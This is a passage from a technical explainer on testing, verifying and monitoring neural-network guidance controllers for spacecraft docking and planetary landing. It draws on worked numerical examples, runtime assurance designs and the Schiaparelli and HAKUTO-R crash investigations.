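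Even the hostile pilot may not be the worst possible, because its rule is based only on the next second. A choice that brings the aircraft closer now may lead to better advice from the network later. Choosing among three options each second for ten seconds allows up to 59,049 sequences, and each column of the table uses one rule to pick among them.

In *adaptive stress testing*, a program learns how to choose the disturbances instead of following a fixed rule. It plays against the controller in a simulator, usually by reinforcement learning or a tree search, and may choose a gust, a sensor error or a thruster fault at each step. A typical reward is

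*the sum of log p(dₜ) over the flight, minus a penalty if the controller survives*

Here *p(dₜ)* is the probability, or probability density, of the disturbance *dₜ* at time *t*. The further the flight stayed from failure, the larger the penalty. The program therefore first learns to cause failures, then learns to cause them with the most likely disturbances it can find.

An invented docking flight illustrates such a failure. The deputy is due to finish a 25-second phase 0.1 metres per second below the speed limit. Each second, thruster errors change its speed by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005 metres per second, and nothing corrects them. A single error would have to be 20 standard deviations to reach the limit. The most likely failure is 25 errors of 0.004 that all increase the speed, each only 0.8 standard deviations and too small to look unusual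 in a flight log.

If the network corrects part of the error every second, the largest errors in the most likely failure come near the end, because the network has less time to remove them. An engineer who sees this might ask for a wider margin just before the handover to the next phase.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

Finding the most likely failure does not show how often failures happen. In the same example, the sum of the 25 errors has a standard deviation of 0.025 metres per second, so reaching 0.1 metres per second takes a deviation four times that size. The probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 7 million simulated flights to estimate it to within about 7 per cent.

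*Importance sampling* gets there with far fewer. The simulator deliberately draws the errors from a distribution where failures are common, and then gives each failed flight a weight that corrects for this:

*weight = real probability of the flight's errors ÷ probability under the altered distribution*

The failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed flights, divided by the number of all flights.

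Testers can use the most likely failure to decide how to alter the distribution. If the average error is 0.004 instead of zero, about half of the flights fail. Each failure is then weighted by *exp(8 − 160D)*, where *D* is the total of the flight's errors. A flight that only just fails, with *D* = 0.1, counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one with *D* = 0.11 counts as 0.00007. A thousand flights from the altered distribution give the failure rate to within about 7 per cent, the same accuracy as the 7 million from the original one.

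The estimate can be too low if the altered distribution rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the deputy also fails if it ends the phase 0.1 metres per second too slow, because it arrives late. By symmetry, this doubles the true failure rate. But the altered errors nearly always speed the craft up, so the thousand flights would include no slow failures. The estimate would be half the true rate and would look just as precise. A tester therefore has to search for several kinds of failure first, then mix altered distributions that cover each of them.

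Both methods also depend on the assumed probabilities. If the real thruster errors have a standard deviation of 0.006 instead of 0.005, the chance of breaking the limit rises to about 43 in 100,000, more than 13 times as high.

### Proofs, failures and empty searches

JuliaReach's proof for the docking network covers every starting state in the halved velocity range. It holds only for the modelled dynamics, with perfect state estimates and commands that arrive on time. Adding errors to the model makes the boxes wider and the proof harder.

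The proof program can also be wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that an enclosure CORA computed for a quadrotor did not contain the simulated flights. A correct enclosure must always contain them. Running some random simulations and checking that they stay inside the enclosure takes little computation and can catch this kind of mistake.

A single failure is enough to show that the controller is unsafe somewhere in the set, and an engineer can replay the flight to find out why. CORA and JuliaReach repeat a failed simulation with guaranteed error bounds, to rule out rounding errors as the cause. But one failure doesn't show how many others there are. If it occurs only under extremely unlikely disturbances, fixing it may also be less urgent than fixing a more ordinary fault.

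A search that finds no failures is the weakest of these results, and its value depends on how the program searched. The earlier bound of about 0.3 per cent on the probability of failure, from a thousand random flights without one, assumes that the flights were drawn independently from the starting conditions the mission would produce. It does not hold when an optimiser chose the flights. Flights chosen this way are better at exposing a weakness, but if they expose none, there is no general formula for converting that result into a probability of failure.

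The 2026 results neither prove safety nor identify a failure in the part of the docking problem outside the halved velocity range. Simulated flights there looked safe, but the enclosures were too wide to confirm this. A mission could avoid this gap by requiring the previous phase to deliver the deputy at no more than 0.14 metres per second along each axis. The operating region would then lie inside the region proved safe for the first 40 seconds.

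## A docking network with a monitor and a backup controller

If engineers can't prove in advance that a docking network is safe, they can add a monitor that checks each command during flight, before it reaches the thrusters, and changes or replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. This is called *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 case in which the controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

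That system didn't need any information about how the pilot made decisions. A monitor for a network doesn't need information about how the network works either, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor and the backup again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the network itself.

### Switching to a backup

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, designed four monitors for a 12-kilogram deputy whose speed limit falls as it nears the chief. They distinguish the *allowed set*, which contains every state that obeys the speed limit now, from the *safe set*, which contains only the allowed states from which the craft can keep obeying it with the thrusters it has.

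A switching monitor repeats three steps:

1. Predict the state at the end of the next time step if the thrusters carry out the network's command.
2. If that state is in the safe set, pass the command on unchanged.
3. If not, send the backup controller's command instead.

An *explicit* monitor uses a formula for the safe set. An *implicit* monitor works without one by simulating the backup controller from the predicted state and checking that the craft stays within the limit. Because the simulation can cover only a finite time, the backup should take the craft somewhere it can stay indefinitely.

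Docking offers such places. If a deputy is 100 metres above the chief and drifting backwards along the orbit at 0.205 metres per second, it will circle the chief every 102 minutes with its thrusters off. Its path is an ellipse 200 metres by 400. It never comes closer than 100 metres and always stays below the speed limit.

Dunlap and colleagues also show that with strong enough thrusters, the safe set is the whole allowed set. Their formula compares the thrusters' force directly with an acceleration, when the force should first be divided by the deputy's mass. With that correction, their condition holds out to about 2.9 kilometres instead of the 10 they assume, which is still more than enough for a docking that starts 100 metres away.

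The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. In Dunlap and colleagues' scheme, the ordinary monitor does so as soon as the network's command is safe again. If that monitor is insufficient or a fault impairs it, a second monitor switches to the backup controller and keeps the backup in control until a specified condition is met. The last resort is an emergency mode, such as pointing the solar panels at the Sun and waiting.

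### Changing the command as little as possible

A filtering monitor corrects the network's command instead of replacing it. It chooses the command closest to the network's that still satisfies a *barrier condition*. Let *h* be the margin below the speed limit, so the craft is within the limit as long as *h* is not negative. The condition is

*dh/dt ≥ −βh*

with a positive number *β*. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and it may not shrink at all when it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, *h* stays at or above *h(0)exp(−βt)* and never becomes negative.

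The straight-line approach from the reachability example shows what the filter does. The deputy is at distance *s* and closing at speed *v*, the limit is 0.2 + 0.002*s*, and *a* is its acceleration towards the chief. The margin is

*h = 0.2 + 0.002s − v*

and it changes at the rate *−0.002v − a*, because *s* shrinks at the rate *v*. With *β* = 0.1 per second, the condition becomes

*a ≤ 0.1h − 0.002v*

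At 100 metres, the limit is 0.4 metres per second. Suppose the network asks for half a newton towards the chief:

| Closing speed | Margin | Thrust the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.235 N towards the chief |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.113 N towards the chief |
| 0.39 m/s | 0.01 m/s | 0.003 N towards the chief |
| 0.40 m/s | 0 | 0.010 N of braking |

With the same network, a switching monitor would intervene later than the filter and less gently. If the deputy starts at 0.30 metres per second and the network commands half a newton every second, the monitor passes the first two commands and the speed rises to 0.383 metres per second. The third would raise it to 0.425, so the monitor switches to the backup controller.

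The guarantee assumes that the thrust can change continuously. If the craft holds each command for one second, *β* must stay below about 1 per second, or the margin can fall below zero before the next command.

It also assumes that the equations of motion are exact. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, make the condition hold for any disturbance up to a known size, and tested their controller in simulations of a docking and an asteroid landing. In the example, an unknown push of up to 0.0005 metres per second squared would tighten the condition to

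*a ≤ 0.1h − 0.002v − 0.0005*

When there is no push, the craft then stays at least 0.005 metres per second below the limit. Allowing for the worst case always rules out some usable states in this way. An error in the speed estimate needs a separate margin, because the monitor uses the same navigation data as the network.

### Training with the monitor switched on

A monitor can also protect the simulated craft during training. The network might then learn to rely on the monitor and dock badly without it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 networks by reinforcement learning, some with a monitor and some without, and tested each one both ways.

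The table shows results for two-dimensional docking flights that start from rest at a distance of 100 to 150 metres. Each figure is an average over ten networks with 100 flights each. A violation is one time step in which the craft breaks a speed limit.

| Monitor | Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Violations per flight, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | No monitor, penalty for violations | 67.2% | 68.3% | 1.1 |
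| | Monitor, no penalty | 85.3% | 83.2% | 155 |
| | Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88.2% | 89.2% | 1.2 |
| Implicit switching | No monitor, penalty for violations | 91.0% | 92.7% | 1.0 |
| | Monitor, no penalty | 92.0% | 34.1% | 148 |
| | Monitor, penalty for interventions | 73.1% | 46.0% | 148 |
| Explicit filter | No monitor, penalty for violations | 68.3% | 69.2% | 1.2 |
| | Monitor, no penalty | 95.7% | 23.2% | 127 |
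| | Monitor, penalty for interventions | 93.3% | 79.7% | 153 |
| Implicit filter | No monitor, penalty for violations | 78.1% | 75.5% | 1.0 |
| | Monitor, no penalty | 96.1% | 18.8% | 115 |
| | Monitor, penalty for interventions | 94.8% | 76.9% | 156 |

The networks trained with a filter and no penalty have the highest success rates in the table, but only while the filter is on. Without the explicit filter, they broke the speed limit in 127 of the 137 steps of an average flight. The filter corrected their speed throughout training, so they never had to learn to control it.

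Hamilton and colleagues found that the networks sometimes depend on the monitor. They tested for dependence by switching the monitor off and looking for a large drop in success and reward. Networks trained with explicit switching and no penalty docked almost as often without the monitor, but broke the limit for two-thirds of the flight, so success alone would not reveal their dependence. In two dimensions, a penalty for each intervention prevented dependence with explicit switching, but not with the other three monitors. In three dimensions, it also worked with implicit switching.

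Small differences between the training methods mean little. Networks trained by the same method, without a monitor, docked in 68 to 93 per cent of flights across the four experiments when also flown without one. The large drops are more reliable because they compare the same networks with the monitor on and off.

The results also raise doubts about some of the monitors. Networks trained with the explicit switching monitor but without a penalty scored −22.5 on average with the monitor on. Each step over the speed limit lowers the score by at least 0.1, and each intervention lowers it by only 0.001, so these craft must often have exceeded the limit even with the monitor active. In three dimensions, the implicit filter intervened at every step and cut the success rate of networks trained without a monitor from 80 per cent to 3 per cent.

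Hamilton and colleagues found that a penalty for violations, with no monitor, worked most consistently. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a benefit from training with a monitor on three other tasks (a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor). Without the monitor and its penalty, the quadrotor strayed about three times as far by one measure. Because the experiment removed both together, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the monitor.

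### When a takeover comes too late

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, so it is in the allowed set, but it can't stop in time, so it isn't in the safe set. A monitor that reacts only after the car breaks a rule would act too late to prevent the crash.

A lander falling straight down has a last altitude at which a takeover can save it. With full thrust *T*, mass *m* and gravity *g*, its net deceleration is *a = T/m − g*. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v/2*, so the lander needs a height of

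*h = v²/(2a)*

For the 10,000-kilogram lunar lander from the earlier examples, *a* is 2.78 metres per second squared, again ignoring the propellant burned. At 50 metres per second, it must be at full thrust by 450 metres.

A takeover also takes time. If the monitor and engine need *τ* seconds to respond and the engine is off until then, the lander falls further and picks up speed, so the height becomes

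*h = vτ + ½gτ² + (v + gτ)²/(2a)*

| Speed | Instant full thrust | After a 1-second delay | After the delay, with 10% less thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 162 m | 211 m | 244 m |
| 50 m/s | 450 m | 530 m | 620 m |
| 70 m/s | 881 m | 993 m | 1,167 m |

If the craft is tilted, the backup also has to turn it upright. A lander tilted by 20 degrees that turns at 4 degrees per second needs five seconds to do this. If it is falling at 50 metres per second and keeps its engine off during the turn, it must start turning at 877 metres, almost twice the height given by the simple formula.

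These margins conflict with fuel-optimal guidance, which starts the final burn at the lowest altitude from which full thrust can still stop the lander. A monitor that allows for the delay and the weaker engine would take over from a perfect fuel-optimal network about 100 metres above the planned start of the burn, or two seconds before it. The designer must either train the network on descents that keep some thrust in reserve or accept that the backup will land the craft every time.

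Docking is much easier to monitor than landing. If the deputy's thrusters each give 1 newton, it can stop from 0.4 metres per second in less than a metre, then wait on an ellipse around the chief. A lander can't wait, so its backup controller has to land it or make it climb away, and both use propellant.

### Recognising unfamiliar states

Another kind of monitor checks whether the current state resembles the training data. Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Rendezvous*, prove a bound that explains why distance from the data matters. If *r* is the distance from the state *x* to the nearest training state, then

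*|N(x) − u\*(x)| ≤ ε + r(Lₙ + Lᵤ)*

Here *ε* is the largest imitation error at any training state, and *Lₙ* and *Lᵤ* are the fastest rates at which the network's and the expert's commands can change with the state. Suppose *ε* is 0.02 newtons and each command changes by at most 0.05 newtons per metre. The network's command can then differ from the expert's by at most 0.32 newtons at three metres from the nearest training state. A monitor could compute this limit during the flight and switch to the backup controller when the limit exceeds the error the mission can tolerate.

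Tsukamoto and colleagues can set *Lₙ* by limiting the network's weights during training. The expert's *Lᵤ* is harder to control. For a fuel-optimal lander, the jump in the throttle makes *Lᵤ* infinite, so the bound gives no information. The distance *r* also depends on the units, because someone has to choose how many metres count as much as one metre per second.

Engineers can choose the alarm threshold by *conformal prediction*. They simulate, say, 999 flights that were not used in training and record the largest distance *r* in each. The threshold is the 990th smallest of these values. If the real flight comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 per cent, whatever the shape of that distribution.

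Because each flight supplies one value, the alarm rate applies to whole flights. With a threshold based on single states, a 1 per cent alarm rate would mean about four false alarms in a flight of 400 commands. The guarantee covers only false alarms on ordinary flights, not how many dangerous flights the monitor will catch.

The landing tests by Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo show that a state's unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to whether it is unsafe. A monitor that flagged every start outside the training ranges would have flagged all 2,000 of the simple spacecraft's flights from outside those ranges, but 1,466 of them landed within tolerance. The same monitor would have missed all 50 failures among the rocket's 1,000 propellant-saving flights from inside its training ranges. A distance monitor might do better than these simple range checks, but it would still measure how closely a state resembles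 the training data, not whether the state is safe.

A monitor that measures distance from the training data can't replace one that calculates whether the backup can still save the craft. The hovering lander from the first section is far from its network's training data, but it has time for a cautious handover. A lander at 450 metres falling at 50 metres per second may be well within the training data, because optimal landings start their final burn there, but if its engine is slightly weak, the backup needed to take over at a higher altitude.

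### A tracking controller on top of the network

In *Neural-Rendezvous*, Tsukamoto and colleagues designed a controller of the same name for meeting interstellar objects, such as the comet Borisov, discovered in 2019. These objects pass at tens of kilometres per second on poorly known orbits, so the craft has to correct its path quickly during the last day before the encounter. Solving the full guidance problem a single time took about 2,000 seconds on a laptop. A network with six hidden layers of 64 neurons imitates the solver and gives a command in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

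A tracking controller then corrects the network's commands when needed to keep the craft close to a reference trajectory. Software computes this trajectory by integrating the equations of motion backwards from the desired meeting point with the network in control, so the trajectory ends exactly on target. The tracking controller compares the craft with the trajectory and calculates a combined error, the velocity error plus *λ* times the position error. If the network's command makes this error shrink fast enough, the controller leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it adds the smallest correction that makes the error shrink fast enough, much like the docking filter.

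At first, the network alone steers the spacecraft, because the estimate of the object's position may be off by 10,000 kilometres along its path, and a trajectory based on that estimate would be poor. Once the calculated upper bound on the final miss distance falls below a limit set for the mission, the tracking controller switches on and stays on.

Ignoring the propellant burned, the bound on the average miss is

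*exp(−λt)·d + [(exp(−αt) − exp(−λt))/(λ − α)]·e + w*

where *t* is the time left at switch-on, *d* the position error then, *e* the combined error and *w* the effect of navigation errors. The rates *λ* and *α* are design choices. In the simulations, *λ* is 0.0013 and *α* is 0.00000089 per second, with 60,000 seconds left. The first term practically vanishes, and the second is about 730 seconds times *e*, so a combined error of 1 metre per second could add 730 metres to the miss. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe the bound as exponentially decreasing, but with so small an *α*, the guaranteed reduction in the combined error over those 60,000 seconds is only 5 per cent.

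The bound doesn't require the network to copy the solver accurately. It does depend on these assumptions:

- The equations of motion are known, and the only disturbance is the error in the state estimates. (Extensions of the proof cover other bounded or random disturbances.)
- The navigation errors stay, with a known probability, within the range where the navigation software works, and their average size has a known limit.
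- Once the navigation error is below a chosen size at switch-on, it stays below it with a known probability.
- The correction changes at a limited rate with the state inside a tube around the planned trajectory of the craft and another around that of the object.
- The object stays inside its tube, and both estimated states are far enough inside their tubes at switch-on.
- The thrusters can deliver the correction. The formula for the smallest correction has no thrust limit, and Tsukamoto and colleagues acknowledge that it can ask for more than the engine has. They describe how to add simple limits, but the proof that a suitable correction always exists doesn't include them.

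The probability in the bound is a product of four factors, one of which is *1 − 1/k*. Here *k* is the navigation error the proof allows at switch-on, divided by the expected error. For that factor alone to reach 99 per cent, *k* must be 100. The tubes must then have a radius of at least 200 times the expected navigation error, and all the assumptions about the correction must hold throughout them. Even when all these conditions hold, the bound limits only the average miss. If that average is 0.2 kilometres, the chance of missing by more than 2 kilometres could still be as high as 10 per cent.

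Tsukamoto and colleagues trained the network with 399 candidate objects and tested it on 100 others, with ten simulated flights for each. With the tracking controller, the network missed by at most 0.2 kilometres for 99 per cent of the objects. Without it, the network missed by at most 1 kilometre for 86 per cent. The complete controller used about 5 per cent more control effort than the solver with the same tracking controller, and computed each command in less than a millisecond.

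The team also flew 25 of the approaches on a test floor, using a vehicle that glides on air bearings and steers with eight thrusters. The vehicle stayed within the scaled-down bound. Ceiling cameras measured its position, and the team added artificial errors like those expected in space, so the test used real thrusters but no real navigation system. The vehicle could move in only two dimensions, and the team converted the commands so that it moved like a craft with no forces on it except its thrusters.

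## Two landers lost in conditions their tests had not covered

Every test, proof and monitor described so far depends on conditions that engineers listed in advance, such as starting states, sensor errors and thruster faults. If the list leaves out something that happens in flight, a controller can pass every test and still lose the craft. The European Space Agency lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars this way in 2016, and the Japanese company ispace lost its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander on the Moon in 2023. Both landers used conventional software rather than neural networks, but their engineers had to choose a range of test conditions, just as the designers of a learned controller must.

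### One second under the parachute

ESA built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission planned for 2020. *EXOMARS 2016*, the public report of ESA's inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces its crash to about one second of bad data.

Schiaparelli's parachute opened at twice the speed of sound, within the predicted range, and the craft began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. A gyroscope measured how fast the craft was turning, and the navigation software added up these rates to calculate which way it was pointing. The swinging exceeded the fastest rate the gyroscope could measure. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) puts that limit at about 187.5 degrees per second. The sensor raised a warning flag for about a second, during which the software calculated as if the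 craft were turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was only swinging. The resulting estimate of the craft's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli descended normally for almost a minute with the wrong orientation in its computer. Then the radar altimeter came on. It measured the distance *r* to the ground along the craft's axis, and the software converted this to a height:

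*height = r cos(θ)*

Here *θ* is the estimated angle between the axis and the vertical. For a craft hanging straight down at 3,700 metres, *θ* should be zero, which gives the correct height. If *θ* is 165 degrees, its cosine is −0.966 and the calculated height is about −3,570 metres, which is below ground.

The software detected that the radar disagreed with the inertial estimate. But its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault. Because the craft could not land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar readings anyway after five seconds. The software then combined a correct distance with a wrong orientation, calculated that the craft was low enough to release the parachute, and released it.

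The engines then started. The software would shut them down once the craft's combined energy from height and speed fell below a threshold. At the estimated height of −3,570 metres, a craft on Mars would have to move at more than 160 metres per second for that total to reach zero. The engines therefore stopped after three seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). Schiaparelli fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

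### The parachute in the simulator

Before the flight, engineers ran Monte Carlo tests in a detailed simulator of the whole descent. Some simulated flights rotated faster than 150 degrees per second. The gyroscope's limit was at most 25 per cent higher than that, a margin Tolker-Nielsen calls "clearly not adequate".

Only about 2.5 degrees of extra swing separated the simulated case from the sensor's limit. If a craft swings smoothly 2.5 times a second, its fastest rotation in degrees per second is about 15.7 times the angle in degrees that it reaches on either side. The simulated 150 degrees per second therefore corresponds to a swing of about 9.5 degrees, and the sensor's limit of 187.5 degrees per second corresponds to about 12 degrees.

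At supersonic speeds, a parachute's open area grows and shrinks rapidly, which makes its pull on the craft vary. The parachute model left this effect out, though the inquiry concluded that it alone could explain the high rates. The model also assumed that the parachute's position as it began to inflate depended on the craft's orientation when it fired the parachute out, but NASA's experience showed no such link. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the same deployment with its own model, many runs exceeded the gyroscope's limit.

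More runs of the original simulator would not have solved this. A thousand successful simulated flights bound the failure rate at about 0.3 per cent, but only in the simulator, which modelled the parachute as too gentle. A cancelled drop test would not have helped either, because it was planned for speeds below that of sound, where the effects missing from the simulator are weak.

The engineers had not considered what would happen if the gyroscope reached its limit, because they didn't expect it to. They thought the warning flag lasted 15 milliseconds, and nobody measured it when the sensor arrived. A flag that short would have added only about 3 degrees to the estimated orientation and changed the calculated height by roughly 4 metres. The investigators think Schiaparelli would then probably have landed. The test bench also couldn't feed simulated rotation into the sensor, so no test with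 the real unit showed how the rest of the system would respond.

For such cases the inquiry recommends worst-case analysis alongside random tests. Engineers first change one quantity at a time, such as the angle of the parachute's lines, and measure how much the rotation rate changes. They then set the most influential quantities to their worst expected values at the same time. For the next mission, the inquiry also suggests replacing the detailed parachute model in some tests with a simple oscillating force of varying strength and direction. This lets testers deliberately push the rotation past the gyroscope's limit and see what the software does, although it doesn't predict how a parachute behaves.

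The testers increase the rotation rate past the point where the equipment stops working normally, which is a better way to choose the test range than stopping at the fastest rotation predicted by a model.

### A crater rim on a new route

According to ispace (2023), the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander was still about 5 kilometres above the Moon when its software estimated that it had reached the surface. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned. It kept descending slowly until its propellant ran out, then fell. SpaceNews reports that it hit the Moon at more than 100 metres per second.

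The error began when the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. The height measured by the laser range finder rose by the same amount. To protect the lander from a broken sensor, the software rejected any reading that differed too much from its own estimate. The range finder was working, but the software treated the sudden rise as a fault and ignored the sensor from then on.

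A filter of this kind can keep rejecting correct readings. Suppose it rejects any reading more than 1 kilometre from the estimate, and after the lander passes the rim, the reading is 3 kilometres higher than the estimate. The software rejects that reading, so the estimate stays about 3 kilometres too low and the software rejects the next reading too. The rim accounts for about 3 of the lander's 5 kilometres of error. The rest may have built up in the inertial estimate once no range finder readings were correcting it.

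ispace had originally planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, and Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that it tested that landing extensively. It chose Atlas after the critical design review of February 2021. Accounts of the date differ. Mehta has the company choosing the site a month before the launch in December 2022, while *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* puts the change several months before launch. Either way, ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route.

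Comparing the lander's state at the two sites might not have revealed the problem, because height above the target, speed and mass could all have followed the same planned values on both descents. The ground under the two routes differed, but it is not part of the lander's state. An engineer who checked only whether the new starting states lay inside the old ranges could have approved the change without another simulation.

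In both crashes the altimeter was right, but the designers had expected any disagreement between it and the navigation estimate to mean that the altimeter was wrong. Always following the altimeter would not be safe either. ispace's next lander crashed in June 2025, and ispace (2025) found that its laser range finder had delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. The company attributes that loss to the sensor hardware, not the guidance software, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company said its software fixes after the first crash had worked. A test programme needs to include both correct readings that look wrong and sensors that fail.

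### Full throttle below ground

A guidance network given Schiaparelli's height of −3,570 metres would still have produced a thrust command. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and passes the sums through activation functions. None of these steps requires the height to be positive. The last step usually limits the result to the range the engine accepts, so even a nonsensical input produces a command that looks ordinary.

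An invented network with a single neuron shows how this happens. It controls the lunar lander from the earlier braking example, which must open its throttle at 500 metres if it is falling at 53 metres per second. For a height *h* and a descent speed *v*, the network computes

*z = (500 − h)/20 + (v − 53)*

and sets the throttle to *1/(1 + exp(−z))*, where 0 is shut and 1 is fully open. At 53 metres per second, it gives these commands:

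| Estimated height | Throttle |
|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.7% |
| 500 m | 50% |
| 400 m | 99.3% |
| −3,570 m | 100% |

The impossible height produces the most extreme command in the table, full throttle. Far from the training examples, *z* becomes very large, and the last step turns any large *z* into full throttle. The network outputs only a throttle setting, with no measure of uncertainty, so full throttle does not indicate high confidence.

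If the lander is really at 3,700 metres and the height estimate has the same error as Schiaparelli's, full throttle stops the descent after about 19 seconds and 500 metres, and the lander starts to climb. The higher it goes, the further below ground its estimated height becomes, so the throttle stays open until the propellant runs out. Schiaparelli's software made the opposite mistake and shut the engines down. Another network could do that too, because the training data contain no heights below ground and so don't determine which command a network will give there.

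Networks with sine activation functions, like the cloned ones that Holt and colleagues trained, can fail less visibly. A sine wave repeats, so a neuron can give the same output for an impossible height as for a normal one. The network might then command a moderate thrust suited to a state that the craft isn't in.

Schiaparelli's conventional software also accepted an impossible height, so this weakness isn't unique to networks. But in conventional code, an engineer can add a check at the line that compares the height with a limit. A network has no such line, so the check has to go between the navigation software and the network's input.

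### Testing estimates along with true states

Schiaparelli's true state was ordinary when its engines shut down too early. It had been hanging almost straight under its parachute for more than a minute, and a test starting from that state with a correct estimate would have revealed no problem. A learned controller's operating region should therefore consist of pairs of a true state *x* and an estimate *x̂* that the network might receive in that state, including the estimates that sensor faults produce.

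Testing a controller by adding random noise to the true state isn't enough. Holt and colleagues tested landings on comet 67P with position estimates up to 5 metres wrong along each axis. Schiaparelli's height estimate was wrong by more than 7 kilometres, and HAKUTO-R's by about 5 kilometres. Each lander's error came from one event and lasted for the rest of the flight, whereas random errors that change every few minutes partly cancel.

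To produce realistic pairs, testers can run the navigation software in the simulation, with sensor models that include measuring limits, delays and warning flags. They can then introduce each fault in each phase of flight and continue each simulation until the flight ends. Five sensors with four kinds of fault each, in six phases, make 120 combinations. Testing each combination 100 times requires 12,000 flights, which would take about an hour and a half at the speed of Solari's Mars simulator, although the navigation software would slow it down. The controller passes a test if it lands safely or if a monitor detects the fault while a backup can still save the craft.

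A true state outside the expected range can also endanger a lander. India's Vikram lander slowed more than planned in one phase of its 2019 Moon landing and started the next "beyond the designed parameters", according to the government's account quoted in *India Admits Its Moon Lander Crashed, Cites Problem with Braking Thrusters*.

Simple checks can catch some bad estimates. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checking that the height is never negative, that it doesn't jump from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second, and that the flight follows its planned timeline. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would also flag a height of −3,570 metres. It would probably miss HAKUTO-R's error, because the lander appeared to be upright at zero height and almost zero speed, which is how training flights are supposed to end. The timeline check could have caught that error, because the lander was still descending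 on its engines after its scheduled landing time.

Software that checks its readings also needs a fallback for when a check fails. The inquiry notes that Schiaparelli's radar could have measured the craft's tilt from vertical without the gyroscopes, and that the craft might still have landed safely if its software had included a mode for this.

### Repeating the tests when the mission changes

HAKUTO-R's tests were out of date once ispace chose a new landing site. A learned controller's tests can go out of date in the same way, even if the network doesn't change. The designers should record the source of each limit of the operating region, such as a terrain map, a sensor's data sheet or the accuracy of the previous flight phase, and recalculate the limit if its source changes. If the new operating region extends beyond the tested one, they need to repeat the tests before flight and perhaps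 retrain the network.

As a simple first check of a new landing site, an engineer could use a map of ground height along the planned route to calculate the largest sudden change that the altimeter will measure. If that change was 200 metres on the old route and is 3,000 metres on the new one, a thousand successful landings at the old site do not show how the controller will handle the new one.

Hardware changes need the same treatment. To save money, the Schiaparelli project switched during development from duplicate electronics to a single set. Tolker-Nielsen found that this switch, combined with pressure to meet the launch date, led to shortcuts in how the software handled faults. The switch also made those faults more dangerous, because the lander no longer had a backup unit.

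Old assumptions can also carry over into a new mission. When the inquiry reported in 2017, the plans for the 2020 lander included different gyroscopes and two main parachutes instead of one, but its parachute model was based on Schiaparelli's. The inquiry recommended that NASA's engineers check the new model with their own tools. Designers who train a network in a simulator reused from an earlier mission need a similar outside check, because tests run in that same simulator can miss its errors.

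## Learned controllers that have flown, and how they were tested first

Tests in a simulator can't reveal the simulator's own errors, so a learned controller eventually has to run on real hardware. By October 2026, at least three had run in space. One flew a small robot inside the International Space Station, and the other two turned satellites in orbit. All three were trained in a simulator with reinforcement learning. Similar networks have raced small drones on Earth, where a crash costs far less and a team can try again the same day.

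### From simulator to orbit in stages

New spacecraft controllers face what Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, call a "trust gap". Operators don't trust a controller that has had too few tests, and they won't let it have more tests because they don't trust it. Hobbs and colleagues propose a series of stages, each with criteria that the controller must meet before it moves on:

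1. In a simple simulation built from textbook equations, engineers train the network, fly it thousands of times and search for starting states that make it fail.
2. A more detailed simulation, checked against data from real spacecraft, adds effects such as an actuator reaching its limit.
3. In *processor-in-the-loop* tests, the network runs on the flight computer and a simulator stands in for the rest of the spacecraft. These tests show whether commands arrive on time.
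4. In *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, the commands also drive real parts, such as a reaction wheel, while the simulator calculates how the spacecraft would move.
5. In robotic emulation, a platform on air bearings, a robot arm or a drone physically moves as the spacecraft would.
6. The controller flies in orbit, and engineers use the flight data to correct the simulators.

Each stage runs in closed loop, so the network's commands affect the states it receives next. Conventional spacecraft tests often feed recorded data to the software and check its output, which confirms that the code runs correctly. But if the network turns the craft the wrong way, the next recorded state still shows it turning the right way, so the test never reaches the states that the mistake would lead to. Measuring imitation error on an expert's flights has the same weakness.

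Emulation can be harder for the controller than flight, because scaling down the distances magnifies position errors. If 1 metre in the laboratory stands for 1,000 metres in orbit, a robot arm that is 1 centimetre out of place gives the network a position error of 10 metres. A network that works despite such errors has some margin, but one that fails may still be good enough for flight.

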